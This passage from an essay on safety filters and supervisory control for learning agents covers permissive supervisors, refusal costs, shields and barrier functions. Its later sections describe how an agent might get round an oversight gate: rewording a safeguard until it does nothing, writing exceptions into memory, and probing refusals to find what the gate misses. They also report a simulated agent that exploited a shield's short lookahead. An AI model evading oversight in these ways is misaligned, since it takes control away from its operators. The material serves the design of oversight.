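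This argument has a precise version in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not reduce such an agent's performance in the long run. The filter keeps the agent inside the largest set of states where it can stay safe for ever, which corresponds to the set X that the algorithm computes. It replaces any proposed action that could lead out of this set with a safe one and leaves all other actions unchanged.

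The least restrictive filter keeps the agent's behaviour safe whatever the agent learns, so the agent can't do better than the best safe policy. It can do equally well, because the filter wouldn't change any of that policy's actions. A stricter filter might block a step the agent needs to do that well.

Oh and colleagues also trained a simulated car on two driving tasks. Before permitting an action, one of their filters simulated it and checked that the car could still stop safely. With this filter, the car never violated the safety rules in five training runs per task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training. The filter only approximated the perfect one, so the experiment supports the theorem but doesn't test it exactly.

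These are good reasons to compute the least restrictive rule. Whether an operator should use it unchanged depends on factors that aren't in the model, such as what the agent does after a refusal.

### What a refusal costs

In classical supervisory control, a refused event just doesn't happen. A language model receives the refusal as an error and may propose something else, or the same thing again, and each retry requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu show that, because of these retries, the maximally permissive supervisor can hinder an agent more than a stricter one.

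In their example, an agent proposes to enter a room with probability *a* and otherwise goes straight to its goal. The room itself is safe, but inside it the agent proposes a forbidden act with probability *b* and otherwise leaves for the goal. After a refusal, it chooses again with the same probabilities.

The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent enter. The agent makes one call at the start, and with probability *a* it then needs an average of 1/(1 − *b*) calls to get out of the room. The expected total is

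1 + *a*/(1 − *b*).

A stricter supervisor keeps the agent out of the room, so the agent needs an average of 1/(1 − *a*) calls to propose the direct route. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.95, the agent needs an average of 11 calls under the permissive supervisor and 2 under the stricter one. The stricter supervisor requires fewer calls whenever *b* is greater than *a*, and the ratio of permissive to stricter calls grows without limit as *b* approaches 1.

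If the operator limits the number of calls, some tasks fail. With a limit of ten calls per task, the agent runs out in about 32% of runs under the permissive supervisor and 0.1% under the stricter one.

The same could happen in the eight-state example. Suppose there are no repairs or changes of model, and the agent proposes a deletion half the time when it has three safeguards and 95% of the time when it has two. Otherwise it finishes its task. The agent then needs 11 calls per task on average under the least restrictive supervisor, and 2 under the total freeze.

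Gu and Zhu solve this with a threshold rule. Let J(M) be the lowest expected number of further calls from state M that any safe, nonblocking supervisor can achieve. When the aim is to save calls, the rule starts from the maximally permissive supervisor and also refuses any proposal that leads to a state with a higher J. In the example, J is 20 in the room and 2 at the start, so the rule keeps the agent out of the room. If several supervisors tie for the fewest expected calls, the rule gives the most permissive of them.

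The threshold rule only removes permissions, so it stays safe even if the operator's estimates of *a* and *b* are wrong, but it may then require many more calls. Suppose the operator estimates *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.99, but the true values are 0.99 and 0.01. The rule keeps the agent out of the room, which takes 100 calls, while the maximally permissive supervisor would have needed 2.

Sometimes the agent loses very little. The release agent in the same paper can run its tests and its security scan in either order, but if it runs the tests first, it tends to request deployment too early. If the probability of an early request exceeds 43/60, or about 72%, the threshold rule makes the agent run the scan first. When that probability is 98%, this reduces expected extra refusals from about 24 to about 1.

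The calculation assumes that a refusal doesn't change what the agent proposes next, but a real language model might adapt, repeat the request or abandon the task. Gu and Zhu also assume that the supervisor doesn't tell the agent what it would permit, partly because an attacker who controls the agent could use that information. Where such an attack is not a concern, telling the agent "no more deletions until you restore a safeguard" would probably save more calls than a stricter rule.

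A rule that counts only calls may also freeze an agent that does better work with two safeguards. To avoid this, the operator has to include the value of that work in the costs.

None of this contradicts the theorem of Oh and colleagues. Their filter replaces an unsafe action without penalizing the agent, and the agent can learn from what happens. They do mention earlier reports of "chattering", in which a controller that doesn't take its filter into account keeps attempting unsafe actions and triggering corrections.

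### Working at the edge of the model

The least restrictive rule permits everything up to the last safe state, so it leaves no room for error about where that state is. For this reason, engineers often add a safety margin, but some margins already follow from the model.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, and up to one litre per second flows out. After each switch, the valve has to keep its new setting for at least three seconds. Their "shield", a rule computed without anyone having to choose a safety margin, keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres and the level has to stay below 100.

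Suppose the inflow can actually reach three litres per second. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the tank could overflow. The operator should correct the model and recompute the rule, which lowers the limit to 90.

Recomputing the rule to account for a doubt adds caution only where the doubt matters. In the eight-state example, the least restrictive rule already accounts for the possibility that a strong model needs two safeguards, so adding that doubt leaves the rule unchanged. If an operator instead required one more safeguard than the rule does, the system could not modify itself at all.

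This works only for doubts the operator can put into the model. If the specification leaves out some kind of harm, the least restrictive rule does nothing to prevent it. A total freeze at least prevents any new harm that the agent's edits would have caused. This is probably the best argument for refusing more edits than the model requires.

An operator can write this caution into the specification by treating every configuration as unsafe until someone has tested it. The least restrictive rule for that specification lets the agent move only between tested configurations, and it permits more as testing continues. Its safety still depends on whether the tests cover the right harms.

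Omissions from the model matter more when the agent is looking for another way to get what the oversight layer refused. An agent that can't delete a safeguard may reword it until it has no effect, or write an exception into its memory. If the model classifies these edits as harmless, the supervisor permits them. A stricter rule would block some of them, but the agent could then look for the closest substitute that is still allowed.

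Defining events by their effects would help more, because a rewording that disables a safeguard would then count as a deletion. The gate would need a reliable test of whether a reworded safeguard still works. The margin-aware gate of So and colleagues lacked such a test.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report a simulation in which an agent learned to exploit such a gap. The agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long. One was safe, and the other gave a higher reward but carried a risk of reaching an unsafe state. With a shield that looked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent learned to take the dangerous road, and its final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of runs, the same as with no shield. When the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road every time.

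They mainly study how to put uncertainty into the model and recompute the shield. They assume that the operator knows which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. Their program estimates a range for each probability from data. Suppose the program estimates that an action has a 10% to 30% chance of leading to harm, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield refuses the action, and an optimistic one permits it. The ranges narrow as data accumulate, and by default the program recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

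A cautious shield may block an action only because it has too little data, which then prevents the agent from collecting more. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose an action at random in 5% of its steps, whether or not the shield would allow it. If the possible harm is serious, an operator would have to confine such experiments to a sandbox. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead computes a worst-case shield from data collected beforehand.

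Uncertainty can greatly reduce reward even when it has little effect on safety. In a task where the agent collected rewards near a gravity well, the cautious shield led to an average final reward of 8.27, compared with 19.86 for a shield computed from the true probabilities. Both final policies were unsafe in about 4% of runs. Caution didn't always make the agent safer. In an aircraft simulation, the cautious shield kept the agent on an imperfect early route because it had too little data about routes that might have been safer.

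### Margins in continuous systems

Changes to a network's weights are continuous, so the theory of safety filters for continuous systems such as vehicles is also relevant. In that theory, the counterpart of X is the viability kernel, the largest set of states from which some control can keep the system safe forever.

*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) gives the formula for the least restrictive filter. The formula uses a function V that is positive inside the viability kernel and zero on its boundary. While V is positive, the filter does not restrict the ordinary controller. When V reaches zero, the filter replaces the controller's output with a control that keeps V from falling further.

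Many engineers use a control barrier function instead, which lets the filter step in earlier. This is a function *h* that measures the remaining safety margin. The filter makes the smallest change to the proposed control that stops *h* from falling too fast. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) sets the limit with a parameter *s* between 0 and 1. Inside the safe region, the condition amounts to

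*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − *s*) *h*(present state).

With *s* = 1, the next state only has to be inside the region. With *s* = 0.1, a margin of 10 can fall no lower than 9 in one step and 8.1 in the next, so the system slows down as it approaches the boundary. Even *s* = 1 is safer than the next-state check that failed in the eight-state example, because a valid barrier function guarantees that some control can always keep the system in the region.

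A barrier filter can be stricter than necessary by limiting how fast the system approaches the boundary or by certifying too small a region as safe. A valid barrier function can certify at most the largest safe set, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes. The safety condition may also demand more than the machine's motors or brakes can deliver, which leaves the filter with no permitted control. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens for a class of linear systems.

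A gate on weight updates can refuse an update before anything changes, so slowing down near the boundary is less necessary than it is for a car, which needs time to brake. With *s* = 0.1, the gate would let each update use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin. The agent could still get arbitrarily close to the boundary, but it would need more updates, which might give the operator time to notice that *h* was wrong.

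The exact least restrictive filter is also infeasible to compute for large networks. A language model has billions of weights, but according to Oh and colleagues, the standard way to compute V doesn't scale beyond six continuous dimensions. They trained a neural network to approximate V, but a filter that relied on this approximation alone allowed some violations.

### Permitted edits of unequal value

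The usual comparison of supervisors doesn't account for how useful the permitted edits are. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) let the designer attach a penalty to each refusal. They then look for the rule that meets the specification with the lowest total penalty.

Such weights are especially useful when the specification allows some risk. Suppose an operator accepts a 5% risk of harm, and two edits would each add 3%. The supervisor can permit either edit but not both, so there is no single least restrictive rule. If refusing the first edit carries a penalty of 5 and refusing the second a penalty of 2, the supervisor should refuse the second.

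With many edits, this becomes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items within a weight limit. Dräger and colleagues use that problem to prove that finding the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The standard optimisation software they use finds increasingly permissive correct rules, so the operator can stop it early and still have a correct rule.

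They also show that a rule can permit more if it refuses at random. Suppose the earlier agent is missing a safeguard and can either finish tasks or restore the safeguard. If the supervisor refuses further tasks with a probability of 1% at each step, the agent will eventually restore the safeguard with probability 1. Any lower probability above zero, such as 0.1%, also works and permits more, but zero doesn't, so there is still no least restrictive rule.

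Penalties can also give odd results for an ordinary safety specification. The simplest method sums the penalties over all states. In the eight-state example, the total freeze refuses a deletion at (3,S) and (3,W), and the least restrictive supervisor refuses one at (2,S) and (2,W). Neither has to refuse anything in states it never lets the agent reach. If every refused deletion carries a penalty of 1, both rules score 2, although the supervisor permits much more. If refusing the first deletion carries a penalty of 3, the freeze scores 6 and is clearly worse.

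Another version penalises a refusal only when the agent reaches the state where it applies. Like taking retries into account, this can favour a stricter rule that keeps the agent away from states with many refusals.

When the oversight layer sees every event and the specification allows no risk, an operator can compute the least restrictive rule and then remove permissions to save calls or avoid less valuable edits. Each removal keeps the agent safe, but the operator must check that the agent can still finish its work.

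### How shields affect learning

The operator could also let the agent choose among safe edits and learn which ones are worth making. Alshiekh and colleagues tested two kinds of shield for learning agents. One gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, and the other replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

They prove that both kinds interfere as little as possible, given the model. Whenever the shield blocks an action, some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far could produce a violation after that action, whatever the agent did next. The action may still be harmless in the real environment. A coarse model therefore gives a stricter shield.

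The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in all the experiments and usually learned faster. But the details of the design mattered. In one grid world, only one agent found the best path. It gave the shield three choices in order of preference and was not punished when the shield overruled it.

More recent results are mostly similar. In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned the Atari game Seaquest faster and scored higher with a shield than without one, even when the shield was suboptimal. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield designed for a worst-case opponent, which lets the agent concentrate on its task without first learning to avoid being caught. But Brorholt and colleagues found that cautious shields could confine the agent to a few narrow paths,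 and that in three of five environments the agent's reward fell temporarily after a shield update.

A shield that is somewhat too strict can therefore be better than none, because the agent wastes less time on dangerous actions. However, the theorem that filtering does not reduce long-run performance applies only to the least restrictive filter. The experiments also used simulated environments and agents that trained on the results of their actions. A language model with fixed weights can learn from a refusal only if the refusal is recorded, for example in the agent's memory. That record could help the agent avoid pointless requests, but it could also help the agent work out what the gate fails to check.
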